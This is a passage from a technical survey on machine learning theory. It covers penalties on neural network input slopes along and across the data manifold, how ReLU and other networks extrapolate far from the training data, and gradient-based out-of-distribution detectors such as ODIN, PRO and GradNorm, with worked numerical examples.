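In the earlier example, a network has gradient (4, 3) at the point (1, 0) on the unit circle. Rotating this point by a gives (cos a, sin a), so the tangent is t = (0, 1), Jt = 3 and ‖Jt‖² = 9. A rotation of 0.1 radians changes the output by about 0.3. If training reduces the tangential slope to zero, the gradient becomes (4, 0). The normal slope is still 4 because the penalty does not act on it.

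Each transformation needs its own tangent vector, but combinations of transformations need no additional ones. If Jt₁ and Jt₂ are both zero, so is J(bt₁ + ct₂). Therefore, a network that is insensitive to small horizontal and vertical shifts is also insensitive to small diagonal ones.

An alternative to penalizing the slope is to train on transformed copies of each example. Simard and colleagues compared the two methods on a function of one variable with three flat stretches. They trained one network on nine points spread over the flat stretches, and another on three points with a penalty on the slope at each. The first needed 8,000 passes through its data to become stable. The second needed 1,300 passes, each requiring less computation, making it about 10 times faster overall. Training on the copies was slow because they were so similar to one another. This is a toy problem, and the speedup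 may be different for images.

### Learning the tangent directions

Tangent propagation requires someone to list the transformations, which is easy for digits but hard for most other data. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, 2011) replaced the list with directions learned from unlabeled examples.

They used a contractive autoencoder, which minimises

‖x − r(x)‖² + λ‖J_h(x)‖²,

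where h is the encoder, J_h is its Jacobian and r(x) is the reconstruction of x. The penalty pushes the encoder to ignore every change in the input. But the autoencoder can't reconstruct two similar training images correctly if it gives them the same code, so the encoder has to stay sensitive to the differences between them. Its remaining sensitivity should therefore lie mostly along the manifold. A singular value decomposition of J_h at each training example finds the directions to which the encoder responds most, and these serve as tangent vectors. On MNIST they looked like small shifts and rotations.

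The classifier starts from the encoder's weights and trains with a tangent propagation penalty on these directions. The table gives error rates on the MNIST test set. The networks trained with fewer labels had one hidden layer. With all 60,000 labels, the two networks that started from the autoencoder had two hidden layers, and the penalty covered 15 directions per image.

| Labeled examples | Ordinary network | Started from the autoencoder | With the tangent penalty as well |
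|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81% | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 11.44% | 6.3% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 6.04% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| 60,000 | 1.60% | 1.04% | 0.81% |

Most of the improvement comes from the autoencoder's weights, but the penalty removes a further 11–24% of the errors. The evidence from photographs is much weaker. Rifai and colleagues tested the learned directions on CIFAR-10 with a nearest-neighbour classifier that lets each image move along its tangents before measuring distances. Accuracy rose only from 25.4% to 26.5%.

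### Manifold regularization

A third method never computes a tangent vector. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, choose the function f that minimises

loss on labeled examples + γ_A‖f‖²_K + (γ_I/n²) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))².

The second term measures how complicated f is over the whole input space. The third term compares the outputs at every pair of the n examples, labeled or not. The weight Wᵢⱼ can be exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/4τ), where τ sets how quickly it falls with distance, so only close neighbours matter much. The sum equals 2**f**ᵀL**f**, where **f** lists the outputs at all n examples. The matrix L = D − W is the graph Laplacian, and D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of W.

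This penalty approximates the squared tangent gradient because close neighbours on a smooth surface differ almost entirely in tangent directions. Suppose f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂, and the point (1, 0) has one neighbour 0.1 radians away in each direction along the unit circle. The output changes by 0.280 towards one neighbour and by −0.319 towards the other. The average squared change, divided by 0.1², is 9.01, almost exactly the squared tangent slope of 9. With neighbours 1 radian away, the same calculation gives 9.75, and about a third of that comes from the normal slope.

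Unlabeled examples help because they show where the surface is. In one test, 200 points form two interlocking crescents, with one labeled point in each. A standard classifier uses only the two labeled points and draws a boundary that cuts across the crescents. The penalty discourages changes in output within a crescent, where the points are close together, so the boundary moves into the gap between the crescents. The penalty cut the error rate from 23.6% to 12.7% on a set of handwritten digits with 50 labeled and 1,957 unlabeled images, and from 36.9% to 33.7% on spoken letters from new speakers.

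Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, describes a class of problems that no method can learn effectively from labeled examples alone, but that a method using the manifold can learn from relatively few labels. This assumes that the label varies smoothly along the manifold, and knowing the manifold is of little use if it doesn't.

Belkin and colleagues keep the second term because a finite sample doesn't determine the manifold, and because real data may not lie on one. They also remark that smoothness in the normal direction is irrelevant to classification, which is true for inputs exactly on the manifold but not for noisy or adversarially perturbed ones.

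### Noise as a penalty on slopes

The simplest way to reduce normal slopes is to add random noise to the training inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out its effect. For Gaussian noise with variance ε in each input and a target y, expanding f to second order gives an expected squared error of approximately

(f(x) − y)² + ε‖∇f(x)‖² + ε(f(x) − y)∇²f(x),

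where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives. A sufficiently flexible network learns to output the average target at each x, so the last term averages out to leading order. For small noise, what remains is the ordinary loss plus ε times the squared Jacobian norm.

That norm includes both tangent and normal slopes, but the normal slopes usually make up most of it. In the digit classifier that Bordt and colleagues measured, about 90% of the squared gradient norm came from normal slopes, so they would also account for about 90% of this penalty. As the normal slopes shrink, the tangent slopes make up a larger share of the penalty, and Srinivas and colleagues found that too strong a penalty flattens the tangent slopes too.

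Saturation weakens the effect for classifiers. With two classes and the usual classification loss, Bishop's penalty is proportional to ‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This equals p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the logit difference. When the network is confident, p(1 − p) is tiny, so small noise hardly constrains the logits. Larger noise can still constrain them, but the approximation no longer describes its effect.

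Noise can also target particular directions. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the penalty on a gradient g becomes gᵀΣg. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, projected the noise onto the tangent directions, so that it penalizes only the tangent slopes. They also tried noise that moves each point along the curved manifold itself.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained small networks on 200 points from surfaces in three dimensions. On a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, ordinary noise left the test error unchanged. Tangent noise cut it to 62% of its value without noise, and the two kinds of noise that follow the surface cut it to 46% and 47%. Ordinary noise probably didn't help because a step perpendicular to the sheet moves a point towards the next layer of the roll, where the target is different. On the other five surfaces, no kind of noise gave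 a clear improvement. The researchers had exact formulas for nearly all of these surfaces, but nobody has such formulas for photographs.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) estimates the directions instead. It applies randomized smoothing with noise whose covariance is σ² times that of the data around the input. If the nearby data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, then with σ = 0.5 the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.05.

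### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy input and has to reconstruct the clean one. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that for small Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best reconstruction is

r(x) ≈ x + σ²∇log p(x),

where p is the density of the data. The correction is the noise variance times the score. Near a thin layer of data, it leads back to the manifold.

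They also show that the training loss is approximately

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²],

where J_r is the Jacobian of the reconstruction. The penalty is the same as Bishop's. What differs is the task, because reproducing the input requires a slope near 1 wherever the data vary.

We can see the result by considering one direction at a time. Suppose the data have mean zero and variance v in some direction, and the reconstruction multiplies the input's coordinate there by k. The loss in that direction is (k − 1)²v + σ²k², which is smallest at

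k = v/(v + σ²).

With σ² = 0.09, a tangent direction with variance 1 gets a slope of 0.92, while a normal direction with variance 0.01 gets a slope of 0.10. The autoencoder would therefore map a point at distance 0.5 from the manifold to a distance of 0.05. Training makes it sensitive along the manifold and insensitive across it without being given the directions.

The correction does not always lead to the nearest point on the manifold. As *Representation Learning* (2012) points out, the score is also zero where the density has a local minimum. Halfway between two equal clusters, the pulls towards them cancel, so the autoencoder leaves a point there unchanged.

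The tangent slope of 0.92 is also a flaw, because it shrinks real variation by 8%. *Noise & pattern* (2025) addresses this in anomaly detection, where an autoencoder should reproduce defect-free structure but remove defects. It adds the penalty ‖J_r − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, which pulls the slopes towards 1. In directions normal to the manifold, a slope of 1 would preserve the defects, but the paper argues that the reconstruction loss outweighs the penalty there.

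### Penalising slopes along the score

The score can also tell a classifier which slopes to reduce. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, train a network with a penalty based on the product

∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where f is a single output, such as the probability of the predicted class. Near a thin manifold the score is mostly normal, so this product mainly measures a normal slope. Their simpler method, TASERLight, penalises the variance of the product across examples. The full method first adds the sum of f's second derivatives to the product.

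For Gaussian data with independent coordinates and a linear f, the TASERLight penalty is Σᵢ wᵢ²/vᵢ, where wᵢ is the slope in direction i and vᵢ is the variance there. A slope of 4 in a normal direction with variance 0.0025 contributes 6,400, while a slope of 3 in a tangent direction with variance 1 contributes 9. Adding noise shaped like the data during training would instead multiply each squared slope by vᵢ, which penalizes slopes more in high-variance directions. Noise with the same variance in every direction weights all squared slopes equally.

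Kozyra and Reinert tested TASERLight on points near a 39-dimensional sphere in an 80-dimensional space, using the exact score. At a distance of 0.5 from the sphere's flat subspace, TASERLight reduced the normal part of the gradient from 0.827 to 0.055, while the tangent part barely changed (6.1 compared with 6.2). Both parts shrank under a strong penalty on the whole gradient, and also under TASERLight at its highest strength.

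The gains on images were smaller. On MNIST digits with corruptions such as blur and noise, accuracy was 78.8% without a penalty, 84.1% with an ordinary gradient penalty and 86.5% with full TASER. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 73.4%, 81.4% and 81.8%. Choosing the direction added 2.4 points on the digits and only 0.4 on the photographs. An older method that estimates tangent and normal directions with an autoencoder reached 85.5% on the digits and 81.1% on the photographs.

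### What each method needs

| Method | Slopes it penalises | What it needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent propagation | Along chosen transformations | The transformations | An extra pass through the network per tangent vector |
| Manifold tangent classifier | Along learned tangent directions | Nothing in advance, but it needs enough data for an autoencoder | Training the autoencoder, then a matrix decomposition per example |
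| Manifold regularization | Tangent | Which examples are close neighbours | Grows with the cube of the number of examples in the original version |
| Isotropic noise | All, so mostly normal | Nothing | Almost none |
| Tangent noise | Tangent | The surface or its tangent directions | Finding those directions |
| Denoising autoencoder | All slopes of the reconstruction | Nothing | Training a separate network |
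| TASERLight | Along the score, so mostly normal | An estimate of the score | Fitting the score, then about the same as a gradient penalty |

Full TASER takes between 1.19 and 3.75 times as long to train as TASERLight.

### When the directions are wrong

A small error in the tangent direction can suppress the slope that carries the label. Suppose two classes lie on horizontal lines at heights of ½ and −½, and a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to output the height. The correct slopes are (0, 1), and a penalty on the horizontal slope does no harm. But if the estimated tangent is tilted by 10 degrees, a very strong penalty forces the slope in the tilted direction to zero, so w₁ has to equal −0.18w₂. Any vertical slope then brings an unwanted horizontal one. The best value of w₂ is

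w₂ = 1/(1 + 4v tan² 10°),

where v is the variance along the lines. With a standard deviation of 1 along the lines, w₂ is 0.89 and the model still works well. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 0.07 and the signal has almost disappeared. The same error in angle is therefore much more harmful when the data vary a lot along the manifold and the classes are close together.

Such errors are likely for photographs if the estimate relies on neighbours, which both Rifai and colleagues and Anders and colleagues found unreliable on CIFAR-10. If some neighbours belong to another class, the estimated tangent directions include the difference between the classes, and the penalty then reduces sensitivity to the difference the network needs to tell them apart. Manifold regularization has the same weakness, because every link between examples of different classes pulls their outputs together.

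Penalising sensitivity along a tangent direction can also be a mistake even when the direction is correct. A 6 rotated by a small angle is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. If the training set contained 6s at every angle, a network with zero slope along the whole rotation would give the same output for both digits. Simard and colleagues warn that the correct label is invariant only under small distortions.

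Whether a tangent slope is harmful therefore depends on the task as well as the manifold. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) concentrates its Jacobian penalty on the parts of a latent code that represent shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Two realistic photographs can differ only in such a feature.

Penalizing normal slopes carries the opposite risk, because a linear model can separate the two horizontal lines only with a vertical slope. A nonlinear network can avoid this problem by staying flat on each line and changing its output in the gap between them, since the penalty applies only near the data. It has less room to do this when the gap is narrow compared with the noise around each line.

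Kozyra and Reinert measured the effect of a wrong score by rotating the estimated score without changing its length. Accuracy on the corrupted digits fell from 86.4% to about 83%, slightly below the accuracy with the ordinary gradient penalty. Changing the noise level of the score estimate gave accuracies between 79.3% and 84.8%.

They also added TASER to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose by 7.4 points when the training images were unmodified and by 1.3 points when some were mirrored. With the full set of random crops and flips, accuracy fell by 8.7 points under attack and by 12.2 points on ordinary images. The score model may have given the wrong directions for the modified images, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

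## How do networks behave far from all training data?

Penalties on a network's slopes apply at or near the training examples, so they have little direct effect on its behaviour far away. Some randomness from initialization survives there, as Belrose and Scherlis found on white noise, but much of the behaviour follows from the architecture. It also depends on how the input differs from the training data. Multiplying every pixel of an image by 100 has a very different effect from replacing the image with an unfamiliar one of ordinary brightness.

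### The last linear region

Multiplying any input x by a growing number t gives points tx that form a ray from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the ray eventually enters a linear region of the ReLU network that it never leaves. Each linear region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. Since the network has finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.

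In that last region the logits are V(tx) + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a. If vᵢ is row i of V, the logit of class i changes at the constant rate vᵢ · x. Let k be the class with the highest rate. Its lead over class i is

t(vₖ − vᵢ) · x + aₖ − aᵢ,

which grows without limit. The probability of class k is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes, so it tends to 1. The argument fails if two classes tie for the highest rate. If V has no identical rows, this happens for almost no direction x, and Hein and colleagues think identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network.

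Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits is zero at the origin and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. The probability p of the class with the larger logit then increases with distance at a rate of 0.5p(1 − p).

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence | Slope of the gap | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
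| 40 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |

The gap is as steep at distance 40 as at distance 2, but the slope of the probability has fallen by a factor of about 95 million. This is saturation again, in a region with no training data to justify the network's confidence.

Trained ReLU networks become nearly linear soon after leaving the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on nonlinear functions, then fitted straight lines to their outputs along directions from the origin, outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, they prove that the slope along each direction converges at a rate of 1/t or faster, where t is the distance from the origin.

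Hein and colleagues also tested image classifiers by brightening images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median brightening factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Many pixels in the brightened images were brighter than white, which made the images invalid. But when they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the confidence still exceeded 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. The overconfidence therefore extends to some valid images, though these are very odd, since clipping after brightening by a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum.

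Some kinds of network have low confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets about the same probability. The output also becomes flat in this case, but at the lowest possible confidence.

### Drift towards a constant

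Networks become less confident on many realistic unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs tend to approach the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 0.1 per class for ten equally common digits. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average target.

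They tested convolutional networks and a small language model on eight datasets with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet objects, corrupted CIFAR-10 images and skin photographs from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data, then averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer on the test set. An average of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separable. As this average rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant.

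Some of the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation. Their predicted standard deviation grew on unfamiliar images, as the constant solution requires, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

The evidence for text is weaker. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection could produce some of the drift by itself.

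### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the network's internal features. A trained layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training images lie largely along them. The features of unfamiliar images lie less along those directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal. The signal weakens further at each layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues also computed the output that a late layer would produce from a zero input and found that it was close to the optimal constant.

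Suppose three late layers of a two-class network each pass on half the usual signal, and the biases favour neither class. A logit gap of 5 then shrinks to 0.625, and the confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.65.

The paper supports this mechanism with a theorem about deep ReLU networks trained for a very long time. Each layer of such a network responds almost entirely to one direction, and the output is small if the features in any layer have little component along this direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, but the theorem doesn't prove this. They also show that a bias in the final layer depends only on the labels of the training points closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the constant solution if each class is as common among those points as in the whole dataset.

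There are exceptions to this drift towards the constant. Adversarially perturbed MNIST digits produced larger features than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant, probably because the attack aligns the features with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The noise made the features larger and the predicted ages higher, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore move the output away from the constant by strengthening a feature the network relies on.

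### How both results can hold

The two results concern different kinds of far point. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the logit of class i as

‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ,

where h is the vector of final-layer features, wᵢ holds the weights from those features to class i, and θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. If the angles stay the same, longer feature vectors give higher confidence.

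Multiplying an input by a large number multiplies the features by about the same number, because a ReLU unit's output scales with its input and the biases become negligible. An unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness usually gives shorter feature vectors, often in unusual directions. In the example with the weakened signal, the network was unsure about the unfamiliar image, with a gap of only 0.625. If the biases in earlier layers are negligible, multiplying every pixel by 16 would raise the gap to about 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

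The theorems don't conflict either, because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues assume its length is at most 1.

Low-dimensional plots can therefore mislead. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make a point unfamiliar is to move it outwards, and a network has few features to extract from two numbers. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, then gave it over 100 million random images of the same size. The images it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained digit-like strokes.

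Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images of ordinary brightness and found that the drift can be far from complete. An MNIST network had an average confidence of 0.99 on test digits, 0.65 on clothing images and 0.46 on smoothed noise. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on test photographs and 0.83 on noise, whereas a complete drift to the constant would have given 0.1.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two results differently. Rocha and colleagues argue that unlimited growth occurs only in regression networks without normalization, and they attribute the drift partly to normalization layers and to softmax outputs, which can't exceed 1. But this limit doesn't explain why the probabilities approach the class frequencies, since a confidence of 1 is also within the limit. Kang and colleagues found the same drift in networks without normalization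 and in networks trained on squared error, whose outputs have no such limit. The size of the input and its features therefore explains the drift better.

### Activation functions

The output of a network with ReLU or similar units typically grows linearly far from the training data. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that the output of a network with tanh units, which level off on both sides, approaches a constant along every ray. The constant depends on the ray's direction, so it need not be the optimal constant solution. They also propose the activation x + sin²(x), whose slope, 1 + sin(2x), cycles between 0 and 2 at any distance, so sensitivity need not approach a fixed value.

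The shape of a single unit is not enough to predict the behaviour of a network. A GELU unit, common in transformers, grows on one side and is flat on the other, but a network of them can grow on both sides. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units to compute x² between −3 and 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and thirty had negative ones, so one group grew to the right and the other to the left. The network's slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000. The output of a similar network with sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, settled near 20 and 23 at its two ends.

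Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 had outputs that grew in both directions. The remaining network had only positive input weights, so its output levelled off for large negative inputs.

### Normalization layers

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of (3, 1) and (300, 100) both become (1, −1), so scaling up the input has little further effect once the biases are negligible. Batch normalization doesn't have this property, because a trained network normally uses fixed averages saved from training, which makes the operation affine.

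Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. If the network has at least one layer normalization anywhere, its output, averaged over random initializations, stays within a fixed bound however far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalization, the average output grows without limit for some training sets. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs even with the normalization.

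As the theory predicts, small networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a small surface area, then tested them on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for those without it, although the two were almost equally accurate on small proteins. A bounded output is not always more accurate, however, because levelling off is wrong when the true relationship is a straight line.

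Their theory also connects to the drift towards a constant. It suggests that a wide ReLU network with very many inputs is nearly constant when those inputs are fairly small, although its output grows linearly once they are large.

### Reading sensitivity as distance

The results on far points show that sensitivity can fall, stay level or rise with distance from the training data, so it is not a convenient measure of that distance. Novak and colleagues' random ellipses can't be used to test whether sensitivity rises steadily with distance, because the points on them are all about equally far from the origin.

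In standard ReLU classifiers, the sensitivity of the class probabilities falls far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that the input gradient of every class probability tends to zero as one input feature grows without limit, provided that each logit in the last linear region depends on every input. The result also holds for the average prediction of several networks.

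Sensitivity stays constant along a decision boundary that extends away from the data. Suppose the logit gap is 0.5x₁ and does not depend on x₂. Along the line x₁ = 0, the probability stays at 0.5 and its slope with respect to x₁ stays at 0.125, however far the point is from the data. Ulmer and Cinà found such strips of high sensitivity in classifiers trained on two interlocking crescents. The slope also stays constant in a regression network that extrapolates linearly, because no softmax flattens its output.

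The probabilities can become more sensitive to the input when an unfamiliar image makes the network less confident. In the example with the weakened signal, confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.65, so the factor p(1 − p) increases 34-fold. Even if the logit slopes drop to an eighth of their usual size, the probabilities become about four times as steep. Kang and colleagues measured outputs, not slopes, so their results don't show how often this happens. But Hein and colleagues found that the output can change a lot near noise images. By searching for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, they raised the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 1.00.

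The length of the feature vector is not a simple substitute for sensitivity. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), halving the length of the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made a standard detector accept all of them as familiar. A low slope is also ambiguous, because the slope of 0.0033 at distance 10 in the two-class example could equally come from a training image that the network classifies with 99.3% confidence.

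## Can sensitivity reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

A digit classifier given a photograph of a cat still returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag such inputs so that a system can ask a person or decline to answer. A detector scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Several detectors base their score on the network's sensitivity, but some treat high sensitivity as a sign that the input is familiar, and others as a sign that it is unfamiliar.

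An unfamiliar input can still lie on the manifold of natural images. A sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training set, for example, is a natural image, but it lies outside the part of the manifold that the training classes occupy.

### Near-OOD, far-OOD and two measures of success

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD images, which differ from it more obviously. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images are photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), and the far-OOD images include MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Far-OOD images are not necessarily far from the training data in input space, since an MNIST digit has ordinary pixel values.

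Here AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50%. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The simplest detector uses the network's confidence, its highest class probability. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this detector has an AUROC of 89.8% and an FPR95 of 37.2%. It ranks most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly, but at the 95% threshold it accepts more than a third of the unfamiliar images.

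### Nudging the input

Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2017. It differentiates the logarithm of the top class's probability with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises this probability. The network then classifies the nudged image, with its logits divided by a temperature constant that can be as high as 1,000. ODIN is based on the assumption that the nudge raises the network's confidence more for familiar inputs, so it treats an input as unfamiliar if the top class's probability is low after the nudge.

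*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) presents PRO, a method that differentiates a confidence score with respect to the pixels and changes the image slightly to lower that score. PRO takes several small steps and keeps the lowest score it finds, because a step that should lower the score sometimes raises it. The method relies on the assumption that the score falls more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

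With two classes, the disagreement comes down to one sign. Let m be the gap between the two logits, and suppose the network is linear over the size of the nudge. As with attacks that change every pixel by ε, the nudge shifts m by ε‖∇m‖₁, where ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Confidence always rises with m, so the two methods rank inputs by

ODIN: m + ε‖∇m‖₁

PRO, with one step: m − ε‖∇m‖₁.

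ODIN therefore treats a steep logit gap as a sign of familiarity, and PRO treats it as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Chen and colleagues support their assumption by showing that confidence falls further for unfamiliar inputs, but saturation alone would produce that result. If a nudge lowers every logit gap by 0.5, the confidence of an input with a gap of 7 falls by 0.0006, and that of an input with a gap of 1 falls by 0.11. The inputs stay in the same order, so the nudge doesn't help tell them apart. It helps only if the logit slopes also differ. For example, two inputs with a gap of 3 both have a confidence of 0.953, but if the nudge lowers one gap by 0.5 and the other by 2, their confidences become 0.924 and 0.731.

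It is therefore better to test whether nudging improves on confidence alone. The table gives the AUROC for the standard CIFAR-10 network, with PRO applied to plain confidence.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | ODIN | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.2% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.9% | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| House numbers (far) | 91.5% | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| MNIST (far) | 92.6% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
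| Average of all six test sets | 89.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% |

PRO's sign works better on the near-OOD photographs, while ODIN's works better on MNIST. Much of ODIN's gain on MNIST could come from the temperature, because a detector that uses the logits without any nudge reaches 94.3% there. But the temperature doesn't explain PRO's loss on MNIST, since this version of PRO leaves it at 1. The result suggests that digits, unlike near-OOD photographs, produce flatter logits than familiar images do. That would fit the weakened signals Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs.

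The temperature also explains ODIN's apparent success on ImageNet. For far-OOD images, confidence has an AUROC of 85.2% and ODIN has 89.5%, but the largest logit has 89.6%.

PRO works best with GEN, a score of how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, this combination reached 91.8%, slightly below the 92.2% of KNN, which measures the distance from an input's features to nearby training features and uses no gradients. On a network chosen for its robustness to image corruptions such as blur, the combination reached 95.0%, against 93.3% for KNN. The nudge cut GEN's FPR95 on that network from 42.9% to 19.8%. Robust training plausibly helps because it keeps the network's outputs stable only around familiar images. The results on the robust network come from a single trained copy, though.

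PRO helps less when the network has more classes. On CIFAR-100, it changed GEN's AUROC by about 0.1 points. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of plain confidence by 0.9 points for near-OOD images and 0.3 for far-OOD ones. Chen and colleagues found that when a network has many classes, its confidence also drops a lot on familiar images, which removes the difference that PRO relies on.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

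Other detectors measure the output's sensitivity to changes in the network's weights, such as those made by training, rather than to changes in the input. For the function f(x) = wx with w = 0.5 and x = 10, the slope with respect to the weight is 10, while the slope with respect to the input is 0.5.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the predicted probabilities, then differentiates it with respect to the final layer's weights. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives, and it is larger for familiar inputs.

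The calculation is short. Let h be the vector of final-layer features, C the number of classes, and pₖ the probability of class k. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/C. That logit depends on its jth weight through the product of the weight and hⱼ, so the derivative with respect to the weight is (pₖ − 1/C)hⱼ. Adding up the absolute values gives

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|.

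The first factor is the size of the features, and the second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Both tend to be larger for familiar inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer ImageNet network with four sets of unfamiliar photographs. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the next-best method, a score based on the logits, and 77.0% for confidence alone.

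When they replaced the uniform target with the network's own predicted class, familiar inputs had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones instead of larger, and the two groups overlapped much more. The same calculation explains both changes. With the predicted class c as the target, the score becomes 2(1 − p_c)‖h‖₁. Familiar inputs have a smaller 1 − p_c but a larger ‖h‖₁, so the two factors partly offset each other.

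### The same two inputs in the opposite order

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on which quantity is differentiated, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability p of 0.999 for a familiar input and 0.7 for an unfamiliar one, and that the logit gap changes equally fast with the input in both cases. The table gives the size of each slope with respect to the logit gap.

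| Quantity differentiated | Slope | Familiar (p = 0.999) | Unfamiliar (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the top class | p(1 − p) | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Log-probability of the top class | 1 − p | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability of the other class | p | 0.999 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two log-probabilities | p − ½ | 0.499 | 0.20 |

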